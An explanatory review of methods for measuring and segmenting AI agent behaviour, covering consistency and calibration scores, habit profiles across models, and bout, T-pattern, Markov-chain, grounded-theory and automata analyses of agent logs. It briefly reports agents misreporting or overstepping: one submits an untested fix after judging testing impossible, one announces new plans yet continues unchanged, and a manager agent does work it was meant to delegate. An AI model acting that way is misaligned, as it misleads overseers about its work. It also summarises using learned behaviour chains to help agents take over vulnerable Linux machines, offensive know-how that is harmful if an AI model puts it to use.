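Claude 3 Haiku's results on GAIA show a weakness in the outcome measure. This early, small model answered about 13% of the questions correctly, yet its outcome consistency of 0.84 is well above GPT-5.5's. The measure records only success or failure, so five different wrong answers to the same question count as perfect agreement. An agent with average accuracy a also cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)², which is 0.55 at Haiku's accuracy and only 0.07 at GPT-5.5's. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but the corrected formula still depends partly on it.

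The same minimum complicates their finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model varies more from run to run because it has more ways to solve a problem. That could explain differences in the choice and order of actions, but some small models' outcomes may look consistent mainly because the models nearly always fail. Rabanser and colleagues note this about GAIA's harder questions, on which some models' outcomes became more consistent as accuracy fell.

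They also accept that variation in an agent's route is not always a fault, since an agent that can take several routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles. They suggest leaving the two action measures out of the overall score when this flexibility is useful.

### Stated confidence is a separate matter

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean how well an agent's confidence matches its success, rather than how orderly its behaviour is. After each run, they asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded, and compared the rating with the result. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds in 80% of the runs it rates at 80. It discriminates well if it gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures. An agent that rated every run at 70 and succeeded in 70% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings would not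 help anyone decide which results to check.

On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.33 for calibration, meaning its confidence differed from its actual success rate by an average of 67 percentage points. Its outcomes were still fairly consistent, mostly because it failed so often. GPT-5.5 scored 0.89 for calibration and 0.72 for discrimination, so its confidence was higher for a success than for a failure in 72% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. Recent models have generally become better calibrated, but their discrimination has not noticeably improved on GAIA.

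Conditional entropy, by contrast, measures how unpredictable the agent's next action is to an evaluator. This is separate from how accurately the agent judges its own results, since an agent could take exactly the same steps every time and still be wrong about whether they worked, or choose its steps almost at random and be right. The agent also gives its rating after the run is over, so the rating can't be used to predict its actions in that run.

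### From single occasions to averages

An agent whose choices vary from step to step may still have stable habits over a longer record. Psychologists considered the same possibility when they debated whether people have lasting personality traits, since a person's behaviour on one occasion is often a poor predictor of their behaviour on another. Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that single acts are too unreliable to settle the debate, and that researchers should average behaviour over many occasions before looking for stability.

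The Spearman–Brown formula gives the effect of averaging. Suppose researchers measure the same behaviour in many individuals on two occasions, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of r. If they average n occasions each time instead of using one, the expected correlation is

rₙ = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If single occasions correlate at 0.2, averages of five occasions correlate at about 0.56, averages of 14 at 0.78, and averages of 30 at 0.88.

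This kind of stability concerns differences between individuals and doesn't make a single choice easier to predict. Suppose that on each task, one agent has a 60% chance of asking the user a clarifying question and another has a 40% chance. On any one task, there is only a 36% chance that the first agent asks and the second doesn't. Over 50 tasks, there is about a 97% chance that the first agent asks more questions in total. An evaluator could then be confident about which agent asks more, but the first agent's choice on its next task would still be almost as uncertain as a coin toss (0.97 bits of entropy, compared with 1 bit).

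The formula assumes that every occasion measures the same tendency equally well and that the chance deviations on different occasions are unrelated. Steps within one run often break the second assumption, because one early misreading can affect many later steps. Averaging 14 steps of one run can therefore give a much less stable result than averaging one step from each of 14 separate tasks.

Totals for a run can also vary widely between runs. Rabanser and colleagues measured this for the resources that agents used. Their score is e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over quantities such as cost, time and number of calls. On GAIA, the 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.77, according to Princeton, which corresponds to a typical standard deviation of 26% to 62% of the mean. Adding up many steps doesn't remove this variation, because the number of steps changes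 from run to run, and so do the choices that make a run use more resources.

### Evidence that agents have habits

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest search for stable habits in agents. The researchers collected 345,667 published trajectories from 21 benchmarks and analysed a sample of 27,803, which covered 80 models and 50 harnesses. A language model labelled each of the 947,383 steps with the kinds of action it contained. The researchers then computed 318 features for each trajectory. Of the features, 211 described actions, such as how often each kind occurred, how often it followed another, and whether it came early or late in the run. The other 107 described the agent's choice of words.

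Zhao and colleagues first adjusted the features for the effects of the task and the harness, then kept only those that passed three tests:

| Test | What the researchers compared | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Stability within a task | Averages from two random halves of a model's trajectories on one kind of task, with the Spearman–Brown correction | Correlation of 0.7 |
| Consistency across tasks | Models' averages on one kind of task and on another | Average correlation of 0.3 |
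| Difference between models | Variation between models as a share of all remaining variation | 10% |

Only 79 of the 318 features passed all three. Zhao and colleagues reduced these to six broader traits. Two of them, planful and deliberate, describe actions, and the other four (talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist) describe language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful models, and GPT-5.1 was the least.

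Under the 10% minimum, these traits may be clear only in averages over many trajectories. A feature could qualify even if 90% of its remaining variation lay between trajectories of the same model. Two single trajectories from one model would then correlate at only 0.1 on that feature, although the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of 0.77 between averages of 30. The test across tasks is similarly lenient. If scores on different kinds of task correlated at 0.3, a profile averaged over all 12 kinds would have a reliability of 0.84, but one averaged over two kinds, the fewest that Zhao and colleagues accepted, would have a reliability of 0.46.

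Zhao and colleagues discarded every feature that was not stable, so the stability of the six remaining traits is expected. Even after averaging, three-quarters of the features they tried were too unstable, too dependent on the task or too similar across models to describe a model's general habits. Their stability test compares different problems of the same kind, whereas Rabanser and colleagues' scores measure how far an agent's behaviour changes when it repeats one problem.

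In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, which produced 4,644 trajectories. They described each trajectory on 23 dimensions. One of these records whether the agent asked the user questions before giving its first answer, afterwards, both or never. Such a label covers the whole run and keeps one useful fact about order, but two runs can share it even if their individual steps differ. A judge model assigned the labels and agreed with the majority of human annotators in about 84% of the cases used to check it.

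Adding up the labels over tasks gave each model a profile. To test whether the profiles were stable, Song and colleagues built one model's profile from a random selection of tasks and looked for the closest match among the 18 profiles built from the remaining tasks. With 10% of the tasks, or about nine, the closest profile belonged to the same model 80% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. With half of the tasks, this rose to 90%. Nearly all the mismatches were between models of the same family, such as two versions of Qwen, whose profiles were very similar.

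Individual runs were much less distinctive. In an earlier test with eight models and 17 other tasks, Song and colleagues compared how often two runs received the same label. On a given task, two runs of the same model matched more often than runs of two different models, but by only 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single label from one run therefore shows little of a model's habits, which become clear when an evaluator combines many labels and many tasks.

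The choice of labels also affected that difference. On the same trajectories, it was only 0.044 with Act-ONOMY, the action labels that Zhao and colleagues used. The comparison is not quite fair to Act-ONOMY, because Song and colleagues recorded only whether each kind of action occurred in a run, whereas Zhao and colleagues also recorded how often actions occurred and which followed which. Even so, a classifier could tell two models apart 87% of the time from the Act-ONOMY labels and 92% of the time from Song and colleagues' own.

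Song and colleagues also tried to change the profiles. They told two Gemma 4 models to adopt, on every dimension, the behaviour each model showed least often. In the larger, 31-billion-parameter model, these behaviours rose on average from 3.6% to 23% of runs, but the effect was very uneven. An instruction to use plenty of decorative symbols worked almost every time, while an instruction to cite sources throughout the answer changed little. Fine-tuning the smaller Gemma model on trajectories from Claude Opus 5 left its similarity to Opus almost unchanged, at about 0.60.

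An evaluator cannot get the same information by asking the models about themselves. When Song and colleagues asked 14 models how they usually behave, the answers matched the models' most common behaviour on only 51% of the dimensions, compared with 33% expected from random answers. Zhao and colleagues compared their six traits with the models' answers to a standard human personality questionnaire and found almost no relation. Even extraversion and the energetic trait, which ought to be closely related, had a correlation of only 0.07.

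## How can units be found in the record of behaviour?

Researchers listed the labels behind these profiles before they compared any runs. An evaluator can instead search the record for the places where one piece of behaviour ends and another begins. Psychologists tried this with people long before anyone tried it with agents. In *The Stream of Behavior* (1963), Roger Barker distinguished behaviour units, which begin and end whether or not anybody is studying them, from fragments that the investigator imposes, which he called tesserae after the tiles of a mosaic. A child's walk to the pencil sharpener and back is a unit, while a thirty-second interval that an observer records as "on task" or "off task" is a tessera, because nothing in the child's behaviour starts or stops when the interval does.

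Barker and his colleagues followed children through whole days, wrote down what they did and divided the record into episodes. An episode lasted as long as the child pursued the same goal. Episodes often overlapped, for example when a child went on eating breakfast during an argument. An agent's activities can overlap too, since a coding agent may start a long test and read a file while the test runs. A method that assigns every step to exactly one unit will misplace some of these steps.

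In Barker's terms, a ten-step window is a tessera, a unit imposed by the investigator. A turn is harder to classify because the evaluator defines it in advance, but its boundaries fall at real events, such as the arrival of a user's message.

In experiments published in 1973, Darren Newtson showed people a film of someone carrying out an activity and asked them to press a button whenever one meaningful action ended and another began. He told some viewers to mark the smallest actions that seemed natural and others to mark the largest. Viewers could follow either instruction, and those who marked small actions formed more confident impressions of the person in the film. In another experiment, viewers switched to smaller units after the person did something unexpected.

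The boundaries therefore depended on the viewers' instructions and expectations as well as on the film. Someone reading an agent's log may also divide it into smaller units where the agent does something surprising and larger ones where the work is routine. Two reviewers who know the agent equally well could still count different numbers of units if only one was told to look for small actions. Automatic methods apply the same procedure to every log, but the analyst still has to choose the procedure and its settings.

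### Gaps in time

The simplest method needs only the time of each event. An animal that feeds in bouts leaves short gaps between bites and long gaps between meals, like the bursts and pauses that Baum described. Suppose that each kind of gap follows an exponential distribution, which means that a gap is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted. Let N be the number of gaps of each kind and L be one divided by their mean length, with f for fast gaps and s for slow ones. The expected number of gaps of length t, per second of gap length, is

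Nf Lf e^(−Lf t) + Ns Ls e^(−Ls t).

The first term is larger for short gaps and the second for long ones. The analyst cuts the record at every gap longer than the point where the two curves cross:

t = ln(Nf Lf / (Ns Ls)) / (Lf − Ls).

Slater and Lester proposed this criterion in 1982 to minimise errors in splitting behaviour into bouts. Sibly, Nott and Fletcher (1990) recommended fitting the curves to the gap frequencies by computer, in place of the older practice of judging by eye where a graph bends.

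If there are 900 fast gaps averaging 5 seconds and 100 slow gaps averaging 100 seconds, the curves cross at about 27 seconds. A cut at that point misclassifies fewer gaps than any other, but most of its errors are slow gaps classified as fast. The table compares it with a cut that balances the two kinds of error.

| Cut | Fast gaps treated as breaks | Slow gaps missed | Bouts found (true number 101) |
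|---|---|---|---|
| 27.3 seconds | 4 | 24 | 81 |
| 19.6 seconds | 18 | 18 | 101 |

The 27-second cut makes 28 errors and the shorter one makes 36, but the shorter one gives the right number of bouts. The longer cut is therefore better for finding which events belong together, and the shorter one is better for counting bouts. The analyst also decides what to record as an event and how many kinds of gap to fit. If one exponential curve fits the gaps as well as two, the gaps provide no reason to cut the record at all.

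The method assumes that a long gap means the animal has stopped one activity. An agent's delays have other causes, including the time the model takes to generate text, which depends on the length of the text and how busy the server is, and the time the tools take to run. Suppose a coding agent edits a file and starts a test that takes three minutes. A 27-second cut would put the test in one bout and the agent's response to the result in the next, even though the two are closely related. On a faster computer, the same actions could form a single bout.

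Psychologists have a smaller version of this problem. Casarrubea, Di Giovanni and colleagues note in *Time as the language of Behavior* that an ordinary keyboard adds a delay of 15 to 30 milliseconds, which can invalidate a reaction-time study if the effect being measured is only a few tens of milliseconds. Researchers avoid this by using special response pads. With an agent, the equipment may account for nearly all of the delay.

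Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *FileGram*, dealt with the problem by deleting some of the timing data. Their system learns a computer user's habits from the files the user reads and changes. To produce data for it, they had an agent play 20 invented office workers, each with a particular way of working. They then removed the records of the model's response times and other by-products of the simulation, which together made up 74.3% of logged events. Some of the remaining records include intervals in milliseconds, such as the time between visits to a file, and these probably still contain delays from the model.

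Gaps in time are more informative when a person causes them. If a user sends one message in the evening and the next in the morning, the gap is a reasonable place to start a new session. For an agent working alone, an evaluator could subtract the time that tools and servers take, or measure the distance between actions in steps. The evaluator could also recalculate the boundaries using a slower server's delays, to see which ones move and therefore depend on server speed.

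### Recurring sequences

An analyst can also look for events that repeatedly occur together. Magnus Magnusson developed T-pattern analysis for this purpose in the 1990s. A T-pattern is a group of events that recur in the same order, with roughly the same intervals between them each time.

The input is a list of events with their times. For each pair of event types, a program looks for a window after the first event in which the second occurs more often than chance would predict. If the second event has a probability p of occurring in any given second, independently of everything else, the chance of at least one occurrence in a window of d seconds is

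1 − (1 − p)^d.

Suppose an agent edits files 30 times in an hour and runs tests 36 times, or once every 100 seconds on average. A test has about a 5% chance of starting in any given five-second window, so one or two of the 30 edits should be followed by a test in a particular window by coincidence. If 24 of the edits are followed by a test 8 to 12 seconds later, the program joins "edit" and "test" into a pattern. It then treats the pattern as a new event, which can combine with others, such as saving the finished change. The program keeps searching until it finds no larger patterns.

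Casarrubea and colleagues contrast T-pattern analysis with two methods that use only the order of events. A transition matrix gives the probability that one event immediately follows another, and lag sequential analysis examines what happens a fixed number of events later. Both can miss a connection when other events come between the two events. If the agent sometimes opens one file between an edit and a test, and sometimes three, the tests will be spread over several lags. T-pattern analysis can still detect the pair if the time between them stays about the same.

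The output is a list of patterns and where they occur. An event may belong to no pattern or to several, so an evaluator who wants a failure rate per unit would have to decide how to treat events outside any pattern and how to avoid counting the same failure twice.

The analyst chooses the event types, the significance level and the minimum number of times a pattern must occur. These choices matter because the search covers so many possibilities. With 20 event types there are 400 ordered pairs, counting pairs of the same type. Testing just one window per pair at the 5% level would produce about 20 false patterns in a random record, and the program tries many windows. The analyst can again guard against this by repeating the whole search on shuffled records.

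Casarrubea and colleagues also warn that searching for patterns takes more time, expertise and interpretation than counting single events, and that the results are harder to reproduce. With agents, a slow tool can also disrupt the regular timing on which a T-pattern depends. Measuring distance in steps instead of time would avoid this, but it would make the method close to lag analysis with a flexible lag.

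MoSeq, short for "motion sequencing", starts with film of a moving animal, whereas T-pattern analysis starts with events that somebody has already named. Wiltschko and colleagues introduced MoSeq in *Mapping Sub-Second Structure in Mouse Behavior* (2015). They filmed mice with a depth camera, rotated the images so that every mouse faced the same way, and reduced each image to a short list of numbers describing the mouse's posture.

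They then fitted a hidden Markov model in which each unseen state has its own rule for how posture changes from one image to the next. In simplified form,

yₜ = A_z yₜ₋₁ + b_z + noise,

where yₜ is the posture at time t, z is the current state, and A_z and b_z are the numbers that define the movement in that state. The fitting procedure estimates the rules, the probabilities of moving between states and the state in each image, all at once. A unit is a stretch of film in which the state stays the same. Wiltschko and colleagues called these units syllables, and they typically lasted a few tenths of a second.

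The output is a label for each image and a table of the probabilities that one syllable follows another. When the researchers exposed mice to a component of fox odour, the mice responded largely with familiar syllables in different proportions and sequences. Describing the response as a single new behaviour would have hidden this.

One setting controls how likely a state is to continue from one image to the next, and it strongly affects how long the syllables are. Wiltschko and colleagues chose its value by comparing the syllables with abrupt changes in posture that a separate method had found in the film. This gave them a reason to prefer one time scale, although the choice still depended on the separate method.

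An AI agent has no posture to measure, so an evaluator would first have to turn each step into numbers, perhaps with a program that gives texts of similar meaning similar values. The units would depend on what that program treats as similar. If it mainly captured the topic, a boundary might fall where a coding agent moved from the payment page to the login page, even if the agent was searching for the same bug on both.

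Liu and colleagues decided against hidden Markov models for their file records because they had no labelled examples of transitions. This is not a strong objection, because Wiltschko and colleagues fitted their model without such labels. The small amount of data is a greater difficulty. An hour of film at 30 images a second contains 108,000 images, whereas Liu and colleagues' cleaned trajectories averaged about 31 actions each.

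### From commands to a probabilistic model

An agent's log consists mostly of text, and two commands that do the same job can look very different. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use a language model to give similar events the same label, then use an older algorithm to find states in the labelled record. They tested this method on HackingBuddyGPT, an agent that tries to take full control of deliberately vulnerable Linux computers. The agent made 20 attempts on each of 12 computers, with at most 20 rounds of commands per attempt.

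A language model first reads the text of every command and the computer's response, across all the attempts on one computer, and proposes categories for the commands and responses. For example, a command that lists the user's administrative rights might belong to a category for checking privileges, and its response might belong to a category for exploitable weaknesses. The model then merges categories that mean much the same thing, goes through each attempt again, and assigns a pair of categories to every command and its response.

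The algorithm, Alergia, arranges the labelled attempts in a tree. Attempts that begin the same way share a branch until they differ, and each node records how many attempts passed through it. Alergia then merges nodes that have the same label and similar futures. The original version, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994, keeps two nodes apart if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) √(½ ln(2/α)).

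Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of visits to the two nodes, f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of visits followed by a particular event, and α sets how strict the test is. The algorithm also compares the nodes that follow them. After merging, it converts the counts into probabilities to produce a Markov chain.

This can help with the agent that always retried after the first failure on a bug and changed its approach after the second. Both failures are labelled "failed test", but their futures are completely different. With 100 bugs and α at 0.05, Alergia separates nodes whose futures differ by more than 27 percentage points, so it would correctly keep the two failures apart. The evaluator would not have to specify that the number of earlier failures mattered.

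With only seven bugs, however, the threshold would exceed 100 percentage points, so the algorithm would merge the two kinds of failure even though the agent's behaviour is perfectly regular. It would need at least eight bugs to separate them. With 20 visits to each node, the threshold would still be 61 points. With a small set of runs, the algorithm can therefore detect large differences between states but will often miss moderate ones.

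In one of the twelve scenarios, an ordinary user could run any command as the administrator. The resulting chain gave a 30% probability that the agent would take control immediately after discovering this. In the other 70% of cases, it explored further first, although it already had the information it needed. A single successful log could not show how common this delay was. The percentage is uncertain. If the discovery occurred once in each of the 20 attempts, 30% would be six attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 52%.

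The full chains can be hard to read. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced one from 57 states to seven by keeping only the shortest paths to success, which showed that the crucial step was reading a file of earlier commands. They reduced another from 41 states to seven by dropping unlikely transitions and merging states between which the agent could move back and forth. The result was easier to read, but it hid part of the explanation because reading a file that was important for success had been merged into a group of general exploration steps.

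The analyst therefore has to choose the language model and its instructions, the number of runs, how strict to make the merging test, and how far to simplify the chain. Different choices could produce different states from the same commands.

To test the chains, the researchers used them to guide weaker models. In the most successful arrangement, a program tracked the agent's position in the chain and suggested one command at a time. With this help, a model with 14 billion parameters took control in 23 of 60 attempts, compared with one of 60 without it. The chains contained useful information about these computers, but the improvement does not show that the states were the best units for describing the agent. The program also discouraged repetition and detected dead ends, and the weaker models faced the same computers the researchers had used to build the chains. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues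 have not yet run their planned user studies, which would test whether people find the chains understandable and useful.

### Language models as coders

Social scientists often divide interviews and field notes by hand, in a process called coding. One version is grounded theory, which Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967. Researchers label incidents in the material, group the labels into categories, and revise the categories as they read more. They stop at saturation, when new material no longer adds anything important.

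Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, automated this process in a system called AutoTraceGT. It takes trajectories in batches of 30 and works as follows:

1. A language model reads each trajectory in chunks of 50 messages. It marks stretches of behaviour, gives each one a label of two to five words and copies a short quotation as evidence. A memo carries information from one chunk to the next.
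2. A second model groups the labels from the whole batch into categories and describes how they are related.
3. A third model compares these categories with the list from earlier batches, merging them with existing ones where it can and adding new ones where it cannot.
4. The system stops when additions make up less than 20% of the changes in two consecutive batches. Another model then writes an account of how the categories fit together.

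The method can find behaviour that extends over several steps. On GAIA, one category covered agents that announced a new plan and then carried on as before. The announcement and the next action could each look sensible alone, so an evaluator has to consider them together to see the problem.

Lu and colleagues compared AutoTraceGT's categories with lists of failure types that human experts had produced from the same kinds of trajectory. AutoTraceGT recovered about 75% of the human categories for ALFWorld, 74% for GAIA and 91% for WebShop. A simpler method, in which a language model read as many trajectories as it could at once and listed failure types in a single pass, recovered 60%, 55% and 64%. Another language model decided which categories matched.

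Two graduate students checked 100 of these decisions. They agreed with each other on 87% of the pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. Kappa adjusts for agreement by chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Their kappas with the judge model were 0.66 and 0.76. The students also examined all 17 categories that had no match in the human lists and accepted them all as real patterns, although they unanimously considered only 14 to be related to failure.

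These checks support the meaning of the categories but provide little evidence about their boundaries. The students compared definitions or reviewed examples that the system had already selected. They did not mark new trajectories to see whether they would find the same behaviour in the same places.

The number of categories also depended on the settings. On coding tasks, the system was normally set to favour merging categories over adding them, and with GPT-5 mini it produced 20. Without this preference, it produced 26, although the overall content was very similar. With Gemini 3 Flash, the median was 11. Lu and colleagues chose the 20% stopping threshold because it was the lowest at which the system could finish within a reasonable computing budget on every dataset. Saturation therefore shows that the procedure has stabilised, but does not establish how many kinds of behaviour the agent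 has.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, give the language model a list of categories, called Act-ONOMY, before it reads the log. The list has 10 broad actions, such as planning and evaluating, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. Six researchers, with help from a language model, started with a theory of how language agents are organised and expanded it using 565 descriptions of behaviour from 20 research papers. Gao, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that papers may emphasise what agents are designed to do and omit details that are visible only in logs.

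The categories are therefore mostly fixed, but the tool finds the stretches of text to label in the record. It divides a trajectory into steps, picks out phrases that indicate behaviour and labels each at all three levels. It can propose a new label if none fits, and it consults a collection of ambiguous cases that people have already settled. It then groups the steps into longer sessions and summarises each one. In a failed attempt to repair a bug in Django, which is software for building websites, the tool found 53 pieces of behaviour in 16 steps. It grouped the steps into five sessions: a search, two dead ends, finding the correct file, and making and submitting the change.

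People agreed fairly well on the broad labels but not on the fine ones. The table gives the percentage of quotations that received the same label, with kappa in brackets. The last column shows the range for three language models, each compared with a person. The two columns use different quotations, so small differences between them mean little.

| Level of label | Two people, 90 quotations | Person and model, 36 quotations |
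|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 86% (0.81) | 72–83% (0.66–0.79) |
| 46 sub-actions | 48% (0.44) | 61–69% (0.56–0.64) |
| 120 finer categories | 30% (0.27) | 31–36% (0.27–0.33) |

The models agreed with one another much more often. On ten trajectories, their pairwise kappas for the finest labels were between 0.59 and 0.76. They may have applied the definitions more consistently than people did, but they may also share the same mistakes. The comparison included only passages that all three models had picked out, so it leaves out disagreements about whether to label a passage at all.

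Some of the most interesting findings depend on the fine labels, which are the least reliable. In the Django attempt, the agent recognised that it should test its change, decided that it could not run the necessary server, and submitted the change anyway. Gao and colleagues identified this pattern from a sequence of fine labels. They then searched 32 other trajectories for agents that recognised such a limit and submitted anyway, and found this in four of 16 failures and one of 16 successes. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time. They consider the broad labels suitable for comparing agents in the settings they tested, but say the fine labels need more validation before anyone uses them for diagnosis.

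FileGram uses a language model to choose the boundaries between units directly. Liu and colleagues shorten each event to about 50 characters and give the model the whole sequence. The model identifies two to five points where the focus of the work changes, for example from surveying documents to writing a report. A program then removes invalid or duplicate boundaries, keeps no more than four, and joins any stretch with fewer than three events to the one before. If the model's answer is unusable, the program treats the whole trajectory as a single unit. The model then summarises each stretch, and another program groups similar summaries across trajectories.

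Liu and colleagues preferred this to sliding windows, which they considered too coarse to separate different activities within the same phase of work. But their limit of five stretches per trajectory also restricts how fine the units can be. Dividing a typical trajectory of 31 actions into five stretches would put about six actions in each. If an agent took 600 actions over a day, the stretches would average at least 120. Failure rates per stretch would then be based on very different amounts of work, as happened with turns in Claude Code.

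The evidence for these boundaries is indirect. Removing the component that stores the stretches lowered the system's accuracy on questions about users' habits from 59.6% to 55.4%. That component also groups whole trajectories and detects unusual ones by other means, so the boundaries may account for only some of the loss. Human reviewers confirmed that the simulated trajectories reflected the intended working styles, but Liu and colleagues do not report comparing the model's boundaries with human ones.

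An evaluator could use Newtson's procedure to make that comparison. Several people would read the same log and mark where one meaningful activity ends and the next begins, without seeing the model's answer. The evaluator would then check whether the model's boundaries agree with theirs about as well as theirs agree with one another. Everyone would need the same instruction about how large an activity should be, since Newtson's viewers could mark small actions or large ones in the same film.

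## Do units found in the data work better than units fixed in advance?

A boundary that a program finds in a log can look sensible and still be no more useful than a cut every ten steps. To find out whether it is more useful, an evaluator would have to divide the same runs both ways and compare the results. There are at least six things to compare, and a unit can do well on some and badly on others.

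| What to compare | How an evaluator could test it |
|---|---|
| Prediction | See how well each unit predicts the same later event, such as a failed task, on runs that nobody used to choose the unit |
| Agreement | Have several people or programs mark the units in the same log and count the boundaries that match |
| Transfer | Choose the units on one model or set of tasks and apply them to another |
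| Comparability over time | Check that this year's failure rate counts the same thing as last year's |
| Cost | Add up the runs, computing and human labelling that each unit needs |
| Analyst's freedom | List the settings that someone could change after seeing the scores |

Fixed units are easier to mark consistently and take less work, because a program can mark the turns in most logs without error. Units found in the data are worth the extra work only if they predict better or reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to count.

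In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) ran a small calculator application 290 times on the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5. A manager agent was only supposed to delegate the arithmetic to another agent. A map of the recorded tool calls unexpectedly showed that the manager did arithmetic itself in most runs. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have missed this.

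Finding branches in the data takes many runs. If a branch occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An evaluator therefore needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a branch that occurs in 1% of runs. Measuring how often a branch is taken also requires many runs. If the share is about half, the formula that Fournier and colleagues use requires 385 runs that reach the branching point to estimate it to within five percentage points.

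### Machines built from agents' logs

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, looked for shared structure in twelve public collections of agent runs from coding, web browsing, customer service and other work. Each collection contains between 184 and 8,337 runs. For each collection, they built a finite-state machine, which is a set of states and the permitted moves between them.

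Hand-written rules first label every message in a run, for example with the name of the tool the agent called. A program then arranges the labelled runs in a tree, as ATLAS does, and merges all nodes that the runs reach by the same label. It also drops any move that occurred only once, unless that move was the only way out of a state.

The machines had between 7 and 43 states. Cho and colleagues built them from 80% of the runs, replayed the other 20%, and measured the share of events in each replayed run that the machine could follow. That share averaged at least 0.997 in every collection.

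The number of states follows directly from the labels, so it isn't a finding about agents. Merging by the latest label always produces one state per label plus a starting state, so collections with 6 to 42 labels produce machines with 7 to 43 states. In SWE-agent, a collection of coding runs, Cho and colleagues sorted 175 different commands into seven categories before building the machine. These states are therefore close to fixed units, and the data determine only which states can follow which, and how often.

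The ICML 2026 abstract of *Automata from Agent Traces* calls the machines "provably minimal", and an online article with the same title (2026) describes a merging rule that depends on what can happen next. The later full paper, from August, instead merges by the latest label and does not claim that the machines are the smallest possible.

### Why replay proves little

A machine with a single state that allows any event at any time can replay every run perfectly, but it can also replay nonsense. When Cho and colleagues gave their runs to an older algorithm called EDSM, it produced this machine, which scored 1.000 on replay. EDSM needs examples of sequences that the agent could not produce, and agents' logs don't contain any. Replay is also a poor test of the labels. When Cho and colleagues reduced the labels for SWE-agent to two, which recorded only the role of each message's sender, the score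 was again 1.000.

A precision test measures how often a machine rejects sequences that no agent produced. Cho and colleagues' machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real runs whose events had been shuffled. A machine with more states isn't necessarily more precise. RPNI, another older algorithm, built one with 382 states for a collection of web-browsing runs, and it accepted 75% of the shuffled runs.

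Long random sequences are easy to reject, because a single forbidden pair of neighbouring events is enough. Even a machine that allowed 80% of all possible pairs would score almost 100% on random sequences of 50 events. Each sequence contains 49 pairs, so it would pass only about 0.8^49 of the time, or 0.002%.

Small changes to real runs are a harder test. When Cho and colleagues replaced one event, the machines rejected 77% to 100% of the altered runs, depending on the collection. When one event was deleted, the machines rejected 61% to 98%. The machines capture some rules about order, but many of those rules come from the harness. In the airline collection, for example, the user must reply to a message before the agent can call another tool. A machine that rejects any other order has learned a rule of the conversation that an evaluator could have read in the harness's code.

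### Predicting the next event

Cho and colleagues also measured how well the machines predict the next event. They used cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability that a method gave to the event that followed, so lower is better. Averaged across five collections, cross-entropy was 2.44 bits for a method that used only how common each event was and 0.93 bits for one that used the machine's current state. RPNI's machines scored 3.40 bits, worse than using no history, because most of their many states had too few examples to estimate probabilities from.

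The machine's current state is the latest label, so the machine predicts the next event from that label alone. Cho and colleagues confirm that its predictions match those of a simple table of which event follows which.

Much of the improvement may also come from the choice of unit. The logs count an agent's action and the environment's reply as separate events, and replies make up about half of the events in SWE-agent. If actions and replies strictly alternate, the current event reveals whether an action or a reply comes next, which alone reduces uncertainty by one bit. In a separate analysis of SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues found that knowing the previous event reduced uncertainty by 1.10 bits, from 2.16 to 1.06. Nearly all of that reduction could therefore come from the alternation that the harness imposes. Counting each action and its reply as a single step would remove this effect and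 show how predictable the agent's own choices are.

Predictions are much more accurate when they use longer histories. The table gives the share of events that three methods predicted correctly in four collections. The last method is a small neural network that can use up to 50 earlier events and does not use the machine's states.

| Collection | Always guess the most common event | Machine's current state | Network with up to 50 earlier events |
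|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 49.1% | 65.7% | 85.0% |
| Airline customer service | 30.8% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| Retail customer service | 27.4% | 72.6% | 80.7% |
| Telecom customer service | 33.0% | 61.8% | 81.2% |

As with the fruit flies, a model that uses only the present event misses much of the order in the sequence. An evaluator who only wants to predict events would do better to give a learning program a long fixed window of past events than to rely on the machine's states.

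The table leaves out SWE-smith, another coding collection, because the results for it conflict. Cho and colleagues report that the machine predicted 100% of its events and the neural network predicted 85.8%. They also report that 0.63 bits of uncertainty remained once the previous event was known. That figure would be zero if the previous event were always enough to predict the next one.

Cho and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, to predict the next event using information from the machine. On all eight collections, the model did better with this information than with Agent Workflow Memory, which supplies common sequences from successful runs. The gains ranged from 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points. Both methods learn from past runs, so the result does not show whether learned units work better than fixed ones.

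On the retail collection, the analyst's choice of format decided which method won. The model predicted 52.2% of events correctly when given the whole machine and 65.1% when given only a short list of likely next events and sequences, while Agent Workflow Memory scored 52.9%. Cho and colleagues used these same retail runs to choose the short format, and they warn readers about the overlap. The short format also won on the seven collections they had not used to choose it, which is better evidence.

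### Predicting failure

To predict failed tasks, Cho and colleagues replayed each run through the machine and recorded how often it visited each state, how long the messages there were, how many errors occurred and how surprising the moves were. They evaluated the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 across nine collections. The replay score alone was no better than guessing, because failed runs also follow permitted moves.

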